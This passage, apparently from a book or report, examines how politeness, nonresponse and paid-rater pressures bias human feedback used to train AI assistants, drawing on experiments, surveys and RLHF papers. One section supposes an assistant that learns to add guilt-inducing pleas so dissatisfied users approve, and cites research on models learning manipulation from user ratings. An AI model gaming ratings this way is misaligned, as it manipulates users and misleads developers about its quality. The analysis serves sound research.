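An uneven social cost of this kind changes only the answers of dissatisfied people, so its effect depends on how many of them there are. On Airbnb, where about 3 per cent of reviewing guests were dissatisfied, the 4.6-point difference between rooms and whole properties changes the overall share of high ratings by little more than a tenth of a point. Suppose a company compares two versions of a customer-service chat, one with messages signed with an employee's name. The unsigned version satisfies 61 per cent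 of customers and the signed one 60 per cent. If the name makes dissatisfied customers 4.6 points more likely to approve, the signed version gains 1.8 points (4.6 × 0.4) and gets a higher approval rate than the unsigned one.

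## Whether people are polite to the machine they rate

A bad rating can lose a freelancer work or upset an Airbnb host, but a chatbot has no income to lose and won't refuse to finish a job over a thumbs-down. If people soften their ratings only to protect someone or to avoid a reaction, we would expect them to be blunt with a machine. But they may also do it out of habit, and a habit formed over a lifetime of talking to people might carry over to machines that talk.

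### A computer that asked about itself

In the 1990s, the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that "computers are social actors". They meant that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with each other, even while denying that a computer deserves it. Nass later suggested that people are more likely to do this when a computer uses language, has a voice or does a job that people usually do, such as teaching.

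*Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested one of these rules in two experiments with 30 people each. A pupil will probably praise a lesson more warmly when the teacher asks about it than when someone else does. In the experiments, a computer took the teacher's place.

The computer showed each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then went through the results. It told everyone that they had got the same eight questions right, whatever they had answered. It also praised its own teaching, so the polite opinion was obvious. Participants then rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". Some did this on the computer they had just used, some on an identical one elsewhere, and some on paper.

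People rated a computer higher when they answered questions about it on that same computer than when they answered on another one. Their ratings also varied less, as Nass and colleagues had expected, because people who tell the same white lie should differ less than people who say what they think. Both patterns appeared with a text-based computer and with one that spoke. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) gives the average scores in the original experiment as 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Which computer people used to answer accounted for more than a third of the variation in scores, a very large effect for such a small change.

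The estimated effect is probably too large. With ten people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.3, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in ten, and when it did, the estimate would be at least three times too high. Finding the effect twice makes luck a less likely explanation, but we still can't trust the size of the effect.

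### Larger groups, smaller differences

Later experiments used more people and other machines. In each, participants rated a machine after using it, and the researchers varied who or what asked for the rating.

| Machine rated | People | Who else asked | Ratings when the machine asked about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animated figure | 63 | Paper forms | Higher for competence only |
| Smartphone | 108 | Another phone, or the participant's own | Same as with another phone, higher than with their own |
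| Humanoid robot | 107 | Another robot, or a tablet | No significant difference |
| Desktop computer | 132 | Identical computer | No difference |

In the experiment reported in *Media Equation Revisited*, people talked for ten minutes with an animated figure called Max. Max then asked some of them for their opinion, while others filled in a paper form, either facing Max or in another room. Those whom Max asked rated Max's competence about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than those who filled in the form facing Max. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that people were thinking of the programmer.

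The result is still weak evidence of politeness. Three other scales, including friendliness, showed no significant difference, and with that many comparisons, one significant difference may appear by chance. The pattern is also odd, because people in another room should have felt freest to criticise, yet the only clear difference was with the group that could see Max.

The smartphone result is also hard to interpret. An unfamiliar laboratory phone should have served as a third party just as well as the participant's own, but participants gave lower ratings only on their own phones. Perhaps people are franker with a device they feel close to, or perhaps holding their own phone reminded them that they liked it better. Another experiment, with 72 people, found no significant effect of changing the computer but some effect of changing the website. If that holds up, any politeness is towards the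 software, and a user who switches from a laptop to a phone to rate the same assistant would be no franker.

The robot experiment, published in 2020, took place at the Bundeswehr University Munich. Students chatted for a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot that asked for their favourite colour and told them it planned to paint the laboratory walls glitter-pink. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet read out questions about the chat, and the students answered aloud. Pepper scored 3.05 out of 5 for likability when it asked the questions itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. If students had been sparing Pepper's feelings, they should have rated it lower when the tablet asked than when Pepper did.

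The experiment had about 36 students in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 222 people in total to look for an effect of the size typical in social psychology. The students may also have had few complaints to hide out of politeness, since they rated the quality of the conversation above 4 out of 5 whichever device asked for the rating.

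Heyselaar changed as little as possible, using the original script, the same self-praising tutor and the same kind of questions with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The average score was 5.7 on both computers, and the answers varied about as much on one as on the other. A rough calculation from her figures rules out an effect anywhere near the original size, but not one of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

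Heyselaar attributes the effect to novelty. In the early 1990s, people used computers mostly for typing and email, so a machine that taught and praised them was a surprise. She expects people to stop treating chatbots socially once chatbots are familiar. But a single comparison across thirty years, two countries and different students can't establish why the effect disappeared. Heyselaar also cites studies that found no effect with familiar technology, but one of her examples is a text-based chatbot from 2003, when few people had talked to one.

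She also mentions that people who are used to cloud storage may assume the computer next door shares its data with the first one, in which case they might have been polite to both. The original effect could also have come mostly from small samples. These explanations all fit her result but have different implications for chatbots. If novelty is the cause, politeness will fade as people get used to the product. If people assume that everything is connected, moving the rating form to another page won't make them more candid. If the original effect was mostly chance, there was little politeness to remove in the first place.

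### When a chatbot asks for the review

Some companies use chatbots to collect reviews of other things. The user isn't judging the chatbot, but has to tell it what they thought.

*The Rise of Robo-Reviews* (Goeken, Tsekouras and colleagues, 2020) reports an online field experiment with 438 people in which reviews were more favourable when a chatbot asked for them. The effect was stronger among people who had received an objectively poor product or service. Goeken and colleagues attribute this to audience tuning, the habit of adjusting what we say to suit the listener. People who had a bad experience have more to adjust.

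Tsekouras, Gutt and Heimbach (2020) expanded the work to four studies with 1,012 people, in a working paper also called *The Rise of Robo-Reviews*. Reviews given to a chatbot were again more positive, and they were shorter. The team named the effect "robo bias" in a 2024 journal article. Rotterdam School of Management (2024) reports that participants in the article's online experiments watched a short film and reviewed it through an ordinary form or a chatbot that was moderately or very humanlike. In a field experiment, students evaluated a university course through a chatbot or a form.

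The chatbots collected higher ratings, apparently for two reasons. People enjoyed using a moderately humanlike chatbot, and some of that enjoyment carried over into their rating of the film. A very humanlike one raised ratings further because it gave people the sense that someone was there. Heimbach (2024), in *Retailers, Reviews, and… Robots?*, compares this to our discomfort at giving unfavourable feedback face to face.

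Only the sense of a human presence resembles social pressure. Someone in a good mood isn't holding back a complaint, so a "dismiss" button wouldn't make their rating more accurate, although a duller form might.

These experiments are more convincing than the older ones because they involved more people and, in Goeken and colleagues' case, compared good and poor quality. They still differ from how a typical AI product collects feedback. Thumbs buttons under an answer are more like the ordinary form than the chatbot, since nobody in the conversation asks for a rating. An assistant that ends its answer with "Did I get that right?" is more like the chatbot. It may put more pressure on the user than the review chatbots did, because it asks about its own work, but none of the studies tested that.

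If every seller used the same chatbot, this pressure would mostly narrow the gap between the ratings of good and bad products, as it did between versions A and B of the assistant. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when one seller collects ratings with a charming chatbot and the other uses a form. An AI company faces a similar problem when it compares two assistants that ask for their own ratings in different ways.

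### Thanking it first

An assistant could also affect its rating by getting the user to be polite before the request for a rating appears. *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?* describes an experiment with a chat program that suggested replies for the user to send. In one condition the suggested reply thanked the chatbot, in another it only acknowledged the answer, and in a third there was no suggestion.

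When participants used the suggested thanks, they reported that the chatbot had followed their instructions and made an effort. They were judging an answer it gave before they thanked it, so the thanks can't have improved the answer. They also became more willing to use AI chatbots often. The acknowledgement condition is a useful control, because pressing a ready-made reply might alone make people feel more involved.

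Thanking the chatbot may have changed people's opinion of it to match what they had just said, in which case they would have rated it just as favourably in private. Or their opinion may have stayed the same, and they gave a better rating only because it felt inconsistent to criticise the chatbot after thanking it. Both would raise approval, but the second would show up only if people answered differently in private.

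Many chat products suggest replies. If one of them offered "Thanks, that's perfect!" just above the rating buttons, some users might approve of answers they would otherwise have left unrated. The effect could be larger if the suggestion depended on the answer. A program that suggests thanks after a cheerful reply and "Try again" after a refusal would raise the ratings of cheerful replies relative to refusals, whatever users thought of the content.

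### Assistants that hold a conversation

The older experiments used machines with a few fixed lines. Today's assistants remember earlier chats and adapt to the user, and *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) warns that the original theory never had to account for such systems. This warning applies equally to the failed replications and the successes.

A human manner still seems to have some effect. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated an earlier study of brand chatbots and again found that a conversational, human-sounding style gave people a stronger sense of social presence, which improved their attitude to the brand, though the effects were generally smaller than before. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, describes research in which people disclosed more about themselves to more conversational chatbots but also gave slightly more socially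 desirable answers.

People may be more polite to a machine when they use their voice. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) recounts an experiment in which 25 people used ChatGPT by voice and by text. They were more polite when speaking, and also rated the system as more conscious. With so few people, this is only weak evidence. Polite wording also doesn't imply a generous rating, since many people write "please" in complaints.

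Users' politeness towards an AI also declines over a session. *No Universal Courtesy* reports this from a much larger experiment, with 1,684 people in 2024. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), it declines faster than politeness between people, and users are more direct with AI from the start. If ratings follow the same course, users asked to rate an assistant after three messages would rate it more kindly than users asked after thirty. A version of the assistant that finished a job in fewer messages might then gain a little approval beyond what it earned by being quick.

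People generally make more effort for a human than for a machine. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that people who believed a chatbot was human rated the conversation as more emotionally supportive. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI could create more closeness than people do, but only if participants thought a person had written the text. These results suggest that an openly artificial assistant benefits less from politeness than a human would. But they don't isolate the effect of politeness, because words of comfort may actually feel less comforting when people know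 a program wrote them.

A chatbot can still make people feel guilty. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) studied chatbots that challenged users' choices, and some participants felt guilt that led to discomfort instead of reflection. Others found the tone rude or wanted a plain tool. An emotional appeal may therefore make some users reluctant to criticise and annoy others into pressing thumbs-down. Whether such appeals raise ratings would depend on which reaction is more common.

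*Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) provides the closest recent comparison of ratings with opinions. After people chatted with a language model, an AI interviewer asked about the experience and requested a rating. Software also estimated a rating from what each person said in the interview. Users gave many perfect 5s, but the estimated ratings were more spread out, with a significant fraction of 1s and 2s.

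This resembles the freelancers whose public stars were better than their employers' private opinions, but we can't attribute all of the gap to politeness. The interviewer was looking for ways to improve the chatbot, so it invited complaints that a satisfied user might never have volunteered. The software's scores may also have been harsher than the users' own judgments. And since people gave both the rating and the criticism to the same AI, a wish to spare its feelings would not explain why they criticized the chatbot frankly but rated it generously. They may just use a 5 to mean "no serious problem".

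### What training could do with a small effect

The experiments suggest that politeness towards machines is weaker than Nass's figures implied and depends heavily on the situation. A small average effect would hardly matter for training if every answer benefited equally, but the average can also be small because a few answers create a lot of social pressure and most create none.

Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's users are satisfied and approve of its answers, while the rest are dissatisfied and normally disapprove. One answer in twenty happens to include a plea such as "I worked really hard on this for you." If the plea leads a fifth of the dissatisfied users who see it to approve, answers with the plea get 68 per cent approval instead of 60. Approval across all answers rises by only 0.4 points, which is too little to notice on a chart.

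A reward model compares answers, so it could learn the 8-point difference. If its score is the log-odds of approval, the plea adds about 0.35 to it. With the earlier illustrative penalty of 0.1 for moving away from the starting model, training would multiply the odds of the plea by about 33, and the plea would appear in 63 per cent of answers instead of 5 per cent. Overall approval would rise from 60.4 to about 65 per cent, but the share of satisfied users would stay at 60 per cent.

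Parts of this are well supported. The review experiments showed that a more humanlike manner can raise ratings of the same film, and that a chatbot's request inflates ratings most when quality is poor. Reward models learn whatever features accompany approval, and *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines how models trained on simulated users' ratings can learn to get good ratings through manipulation. The claim that warmth or pleading in an assistant's answer makes real users hide their dissatisfaction is an inference. If it does, politeness would bias ratings of some responses more than others.

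Researchers could test that inference by taking copies of the same answers, some correct and some wrong, and adding a warm closing line to a random half. Some users would rate the answer in the chat, and others through an independent researcher who promised not to pass on individual ratings. If the warm line raised ratings equally in both settings, people probably just liked it. If it raised them mainly in the chat, and mainly for wrong answers, users were being polite.

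## Who answers when nobody is pressed

If people can ignore a feedback button, few will press it insincerely, because doing nothing is easier, but few will press it at all. Users of Meta's assistant gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. People who respond may also have different opinions from those who don't. The resulting error, called nonresponse bias, is the best argument for putting some pressure on users to answer.

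Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied. If nobody prompts them, 2 per cent of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 4 per cent of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down. The company records 12 approvals and 16 disapprovals. Every rating is sincere, but the approval rate is 43 per cent even though 60 per cent of users are satisfied.

The size of this error is:

bias of the respondents' average = Cov(ρ, y)/ρ̄

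Here ρ is a person's chance of answering, ρ̄ is its average over everyone, and y is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not. The covariance, Cov(ρ, y), is positive if satisfied people answer more often, negative if they answer less often, and zero if answering has nothing to do with satisfaction. It equals the average of ρ × y minus ρ̄ times the average of y. In the example, ρ̄ is 0.028 and the covariance is 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.028 × 0.6, or −0.0048. Dividing by 0.028 gives −0.17, so the approval rate is 17 points too low.

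If a bigger button raised the two response rates to 20 and 40 per cent, the company would have ten times as many ratings and still record 43 per cent approval, because the bias depends on the ratio between the rates. But a very high response rate does limit the bias. If 900 of the 1,000 users answer honestly, the recorded approval rate must fall between 56 and 67 per cent, whatever the other 100 think. If only 28 answer, it could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

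### What silence hid on eBay

In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) estimated the opinions of people who had left no feedback. They studied 51,062 rare-coin auctions held on eBay in 2002. Buyers commented on 68 per cent of their purchases, and 99 per cent of those comments were positive.

The seller could also comment on the buyer, which gave the researchers a way to interpret silence. If the two sides had decided independently whether to comment, both would have stayed silent in about 7 per cent of auctions. In fact, both did so in 12 per cent. In the researchers' basic model, the surplus comes from deals that disappointed both sides and left neither keen to comment. Assuming that people either tell the truth or say nothing, the model gives these estimates for buyers:

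| Buyer's experience | Share of buyers | Chance of commenting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 81.5% | 82% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 17.4% | 2% |
| Very dissatisfied | 1.1% | 41% |

Some people comment only because the other side has, which would also make it more common for both sides to stay silent. The most detailed model allows for this and puts the share of satisfied buyers at 79 per cent, 20 percentage points below the share of positive comments. The estimate still assumes that nobody leaves false praise, but many of the dissatisfied employers on the freelancing site did.

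Later figures also suggest that eBay's feedback missed many bad deals. In October 2011, buyers left negative feedback on 0.39 per cent of 44 million US transactions, while 1 per cent led to a formal dispute, according to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014). The post discusses the idea that buyers stay silent because criticism can bring harassment or even a lawsuit.

So some eBay traders stayed silent because of social pressure, and their silence hid criticism. Dellarocas and Wood therefore wanted eBay to show how many of a trader's partners had left no feedback. An AI company could similarly record how many people saw a feedback prompt and ignored it.

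### Paying for the missing reviews

Airbnb tried paying for reviews from guests who hadn't left one. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) analyses an experiment that ran from April 2014 to May 2016 and covered about 655,000 listings with no reviews. Guests who hadn't written a review eight or nine days after their stay got a reminder. For a random half of the listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for writing a review.

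| | Reminder only | Reminder and coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Guests who wrote a review | 24.2% | 37.1% |
| Average rating | 4.48 | 4.41 |
| Reviews with five stars | 62.9% | 58.0% |

If the coupon didn't affect what the other guests wrote, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars. About 11 per cent of them gave three stars, compared with 6 per cent of reviews written without a coupon, but one-star reviews were no more common. As on eBay, many of the missing opinions were lukewarm. The guests who answered for the coupon had not been harsher reviewers in the past. Even with the coupon, stays that led to a complaint to Airbnb were less likely to get a review, so many of the worst stays probably remained unreviewed.

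The paid reviews were also more lenient, giving the same number of stars to a worse stay than unpaid reviews did. The coupon lowered the average rating by bringing in less satisfied guests, but it made each rating a less reliable sign of a good stay.

The extra reviews don't seem to have helped later guests. Over the next 120 days, listings in the coupon group got slightly more bookings, 3.71 on average compared with 3.67, but the stays were shorter, and total nights and revenue didn't measurably change. Later guests complained to Airbnb about as often as before. They also booked about 1 per cent fewer nights on the site in the following year, which suggests they were, if anything, slightly less happy with their choice.

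One reason is that listings without the coupon soon got reviews too, with a median wait for the first review only six days longer. Airbnb also hid the average rating until a listing had three reviews, then rounded it to the nearest half star, so one extra opinion rarely changed what guests saw. An AI company can use every rating it collects, unrounded, so the experiment doesn't show that missing opinions would be useless for training.

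### Response rates and reluctant people

A gate can raise the response rate to 100 per cent, so the link between response rates and accuracy matters. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias and found very little correlation between the share of people who didn't answer and the size of the bias (National Research Council, *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys*, 2013).

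This can happen because, under the formula, a low response rate does not bias the average if answering is unrelated to opinion. In one comparison in the Council's report, researchers ran a quick survey with a 25 per cent response rate and a more thorough one with a 50 per cent rate. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 measures and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven.

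Nonresponse biases survey results on some topics much more than on others. People who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates overstate volunteering. Weighting the answers by age or sex doesn't correct this, because volunteers are over-represented within each group. The Pew Research Center found that phone polls overstated participation in sports and recreation organisations by about 16 points, but had no such problem with party allegiance or religion.

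Rating a chatbot's answer is a small unpaid favour, so the people who do it may resemble the volunteers. This resemblance would matter a lot if helpful people are also easier to please, but hardly at all if they judge answers like everyone else.

A company could try to persuade silent users to answer, but their answers might be worse. The Council's report cites a 2010 study by Scott Fricker and Roger Tourangeau of two large US household surveys. For some questions, people who were less likely to take part gave poorer data, as judged by indirect measures such as skipped questions, rounded numbers and inconsistencies.

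Kreuter, Müller and Trappmann (2014) tested this more directly by checking answers to a German employment survey against administrative records. People who were harder to recruit made larger errors, but lack of motivation explained only a small part of the difference. Most of it arose because they included more people from groups that were less accurate anyway, and because they were interviewed later and had to remember further back.

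This suggests that gentle persuasion doesn't do much damage by itself, and that a company should ask about a session soon after it ends. It is weaker evidence about gates, since people who get a second phone call can still hang up. The Lebanese medical school's gate got every student to answer, but many answered without paying attention.

### When Canada's long census became voluntary

Official surveys have tested the trade-off on a much larger scale. In 2006, a fifth of Canadian households had to fill in the long census form, with questions about work, education and ethnicity, and about 94 per cent did. For 2011, the government replaced it with a voluntary survey, which Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, sent to a third of households. *Evaluating Data Quality in a Large Voluntary Survey* (Post, 2013) reports a weighted response rate of 77 per cent, even after the agency followed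 up a sample of those who hadn't replied.

Wayne Smith, the agency's head, told a parliamentary committee that more people answered in 2011 than in 2006 because the sample was larger (openparliament.ca). The additional responses made up for the loss of statistical precision but not for any bias. Smith said the agency had largely offset bias by other means but could never offset it completely.

Post measured some of what remained. A short census form was still compulsory, so the agency knew who lived in the households that ignored the voluntary survey, and it could look up many of these people's answers from 2006. Even after the agency had adjusted for nonresponse, the survey overstated the number of people born in the Philippines by 8.1 per cent, in India by 1.9 per cent and in Canada by 0.3 per cent. Nield and Nordstrom found that the survey probably also over-represented women and married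 people.

Bias tended to rise with nonresponse across Canadian municipalities, unlike across the 59 studies Groves and Peytcheva collected. This may be because Post compared places that received the same questions at the same time, while the 59 studies covered many topics and methods. The agency withheld data for the worst-affected places, most of them small. It published results for 75.3 per cent of census subdivisions, down from 96.6 per cent in 2006, according to the American Statistical Association's *Results on Data Quality for Newly Voluntary Canadian Long-Form Census Coming In* (2013).

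People are legally required to answer the American Community Survey, but the US Census Bureau made it voluntary for households first contacted in March and April 2003. *Quality Measures Associated with a Voluntary American Community Survey* (Griffin and Raglin, 2011) reports that 37 per cent cooperated by post, compared with 58 per cent in the rest of the year. After phone calls and home visits, the final response rate was 93.4 per cent, only 3.8 points lower. The test wasn't randomised, but the same months in other years showed no seasonal difference that would explain the fall.

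Persistence therefore achieved most of what the legal duty had, but it cost more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparison of the American Community Survey Voluntary Versus Mandatory Estimates* estimates that keeping a voluntary survey equally reliable would cost at least 38 per cent more. An AI company can't send someone to a user's home, and repeating the prompt instead would be nagging.

Compulsion also works better for a census than for ratings. Nearly everyone knows where they were born, so a person who has to answer can easily tell the truth. A user who has to rate a response may have no opinion to report, like the people who judged the invented Public Affairs Act. The Canadian experience is good evidence that voluntary answers can be biased, but weaker evidence that compulsory ratings would be accurate.

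### The people behind ChatGPT's thumbs

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) gives an early picture of who rates chatbots, based on a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. The researchers recruited people through social media, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. In the sample, 84 per cent had used at least one of ChatGPT's feedback features, but the share among all users was probably much lower because the researchers were looking for people who had given feedback.

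The thumbs buttons were the most popular feature, pressed by 76 per cent of the sample. Sixty-three per cent had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29 per cent had written a comment. Of those who used the thumbs, 53 per cent said they did so in about half of their sessions or more. If that is roughly right, a small group of habitual raters could supply a large share of the data. But people may overestimate how often they press a button, and Cooper and Zafiroglu had no logs to check these reports against.

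Most of the sample were men, and more than three quarters were under 35. About a fifth worked or had worked in AI, machine learning or data science, which is not surprising given where the researchers advertised. The comparisons within the sample are more informative. Daily users were more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak.

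Frequent users may be easier to please, since people who dislike a product tend to stop using it. They may also be harsher, because they have had more time to find its faults. Either tendency biases the ratings if mostly regular users press the button, because their standards then get extra weight.

People who wrote comments mainly wanted to contribute to AI development, give feedback on their particular use, report bugs or suggest features. Apart from miscellaneous reasons, raising a social or ethical concern was the least common motive, even though OpenAI had asked for reports of risks and harms when it launched ChatGPT. The design of the feedback form may partly explain this, but most users may also have had no such concern.

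Of the 78 people who hadn't used any of the feedback features, 35 per cent said they didn't know about them, which was the most common reason. Their silence isn't evidence about the quality of the answers, and a company could hear from some of the missing people just by asking them.

The survey describes ChatGPT half a year after its launch, when about one in six American adults had used it. Its users and interface have changed since then. By May 2024, the interface sometimes prompted people to choose between two responses.

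### A gate, a button or a random sample

To compare designs, we need to combine the errors from silence with those in the answers. Suppose a share s of users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users answer with probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₀. Among those who answer, α is the share of satisfied users who approve and β the share of dissatisfied users who approve. Then:

recorded approval rate = (α × ρ₁ × s + β × ρ₀ × (1 − s)) / (ρ₁ × s + ρ₀ × (1 − s))

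A gate raises both ρ₁ and ρ₀ to 1, which removes the bias from silence, but it may also raise β. In the opening example, the voluntary button gave an approval rate 17 points too low. With a gate, if all satisfied users approve, the rate is 60 + 40 × β per cent, which is 40 × β points too high. The gate is therefore more accurate if fewer than about 43 per cent of dissatisfied users approve just to get past it.

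An accurate average isn't enough, though. If everyone at the gate pressed at random, approval would be about 50 per cent. That is closer to the truth than the button's 43, but the company would learn nothing from it.

A third option is to ask randomly chosen users once each and make it easy to decline. Suppose a product has 100,000 users, of whom 60 per cent are satisfied, and the company asks 2,000 of them. If 30 per cent of the satisfied users and 36 per cent of the dissatisfied ones answer honestly, the company gets 648 ratings. The table compares this with the voluntary button and with a gate at which 40 per cent of dissatisfied users approve insincerely. All these rates are invented.

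| | Ratings | Recorded approval | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary button | 2,800 | 43% | −17 points | 0.9 points |
| Gate | 100,000 | 76% | +16 points | 0.1 points |
| Random sample, asked once | 648 | 56% | −4 points | 2.0 points |

The random sample has the largest chance error, but its total error is by far the smallest. It does better than the button because the request reaches people who didn't know about the button or had no strong reason to look for it, so the two response rates are closer. It does better than the gate because someone who doesn't want to criticise can decline. The company also knows whom it asked, so it can check whether those who declined differ from the rest, for example in how long they use the product.

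Choosing people at random doesn't guarantee any of this. If only 2 per cent of satisfied users and 4 per cent of dissatisfied users responded to the request, their ratings would be as biased as those from the button, and there would be far fewer of them. Minnesota's medical school got nearly all its evaluations while letting students opt out, but it knew its students and could call in those who ignored the form. A chatbot company would have to test how many people answer a polite request.

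A gate may still be the better choice if nearly everyone has an opinion, whether people stay silent depends heavily on what they think, and criticism is as quick and comfortable to give as praise. A voluntary button is enough if the people who use it judge answers much as other users do, or if the company mainly wants descriptions of faults, since a bug report is useful even if its sender isn't a typical user.

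Differences in who stays silent matter most for training when they depend on the response. In the earlier example, version A of an assistant satisfied 70 per cent of its users and the warmer version B satisfied 60 per cent. Suppose 2 per cent of satisfied users of either version press thumbs-up, and 4 per cent of dissatisfied users of A press thumbs-down. The same share of dissatisfied users would press thumbs-down for B, but its apologies persuade half of them not to, which leaves 2 per cent. B's ratings are then 60 per cent positive and A's only 54 per cent, even though nobody has given a false rating. A voluntary button can therefore also produce bias that depends on the response.

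A random sample would reduce this bias only if it brought the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users closer together for both versions. In the example, it also yields only 648 labels, compared with 2,800 from the button. A large company could make up the difference by asking more people, but for rare kinds of request, such as questions in a language with few users, it might have to choose between a small fair sample and a larger biased one.

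## Paid raters under deadlines and forced choices

A company that hears from too few of its users can pay people to rate answers. Paid raters rarely stay silent, because answering is their job, but they work under other pressures. Many have a time limit or earn a fixed sum per task, so careful work costs them money. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, the customer can reject finished work and refuse to pay for it. The instructions may also require raters to choose between two answers they think are equally good.

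### Collecting a comparison

One of the best-documented early examples is InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Those who produced training data first took a screening test. The researchers checked, among other things, how often candidates' rankings of answers matched their own, and aimed for about 75 per cent agreement. The raters then got training and detailed instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

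For each prompt, a rater saw between four and nine responses. They scored each one from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, and ranked the whole set. The screen had a "Skip" button and showed the total time spent. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but these are far from independent, since one careless ranking affects them all. When OpenAI shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

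While collecting training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness, but reversed the order for the final evaluation. A rater who preferred a useful answer with a doubtful detail may therefore have been following instructions. The 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though about half the team didn't answer.

Anthropic took a looser approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Workers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers vetted workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. At one point, about 20 people had produced some 80 per cent of the data. Workers on Mechanical Turk were much faster, but the researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality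 conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, though they could have checked a link with a single click.

### Choosing when unsure

Developers have differed in whether raters could say that two responses were equally good, and in what they did with weak preferences.

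| | Option for raters without a clear preference | Use of weak preferences |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Ties, which OpenAI encouraged | – |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | The weakest step on a strength scale | Dropped the weakest |
| Llama 2, 2023 | "Negligibly better / unsure", after a forced choice | Gave them less influence |
| Llama 3, 2024 | "Marginally better" | Dropped the two weakest levels |
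| HelpSteer3, 2025 | No "equal", but "neither response is valid" | Averaged them with other ratings |

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of a family of chat models, shows that raters' uncertain choices contained little information. Raters had to pick one response and then say how much better it was. The helpfulness reward model picked the same response 81 per cent of the time when raters had called it "significantly better", but only 55 per cent of the time when they had chosen "negligibly better / unsure", barely better than guessing.

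Meta used the strength ratings to make strong preferences count for more. Its training formula subtracts a margin from the score difference, and the margin is larger for stronger preferences:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)))

In the earlier example, the reward model scored A at 2 and B at 1, so a vote for A produced a gradient of size 0.27 on the difference between the scores. If a strong preference adds a margin m of 1 (an invented value), the same vote produces a gradient of size 0.5.

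For Llama 3, Meta trained only on pairs where the rater had called one response "better" or "significantly better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Dropping the pairs with weaker ratings is much like letting raters choose "same" and discarding those pairs. It does not reduce any preference for length or tone that raters share in the remaining votes.

Some recent developers collect several ratings for each pair of responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, used three to five raters per pair. The team removed a pair if any rater said neither response was valid, then averaged the three ratings that agreed most. If three of five raters thought A slightly better and two thought B much better, only the ratings for A would count. Discarding the other two makes sense if those raters were careless, but not if they were the only ones who had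 checked the facts.

Some teams give part of the rating work to language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI judges the same guideline as its human annotators, minus the passages about using language models. For judges that couldn't browse, it also removed the passages about web search. The judges also saw up to eight example comparisons with their details. An AI judge has no wages to lose, but it could pick up the habits of hurried people if the examples came from them.

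### What agreement rates miss

Developers often report how frequently raters agree with each other or with the researchers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF experiment, hired raters matched the researchers' choices 38 per cent of the time when judging sentiment and 46 per cent when judging summaries. Guessing would have matched 25 per cent of the time. For InstructGPT, the raters who produced training data agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, and a separate group who hadn't taken the screening test agreed 77 per cent, so screening doesn't seem to have been necessary for agreement.

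Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two responses. In Wu's experiment, the 50 participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56 per cent of the time.

These figures give a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. Suppose each pair has a right answer and every rater misses it with probability e, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

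agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If two raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate, 73 per cent agreement between them implies that about 16 per cent of labels are wrong, and 63 per cent agreement implies about 25 per cent. An error rate of 16 per cent was enough to halve the score gap in Wu's small reward model. But many disagreements are differences of taste, which this calculation counts as mistakes.

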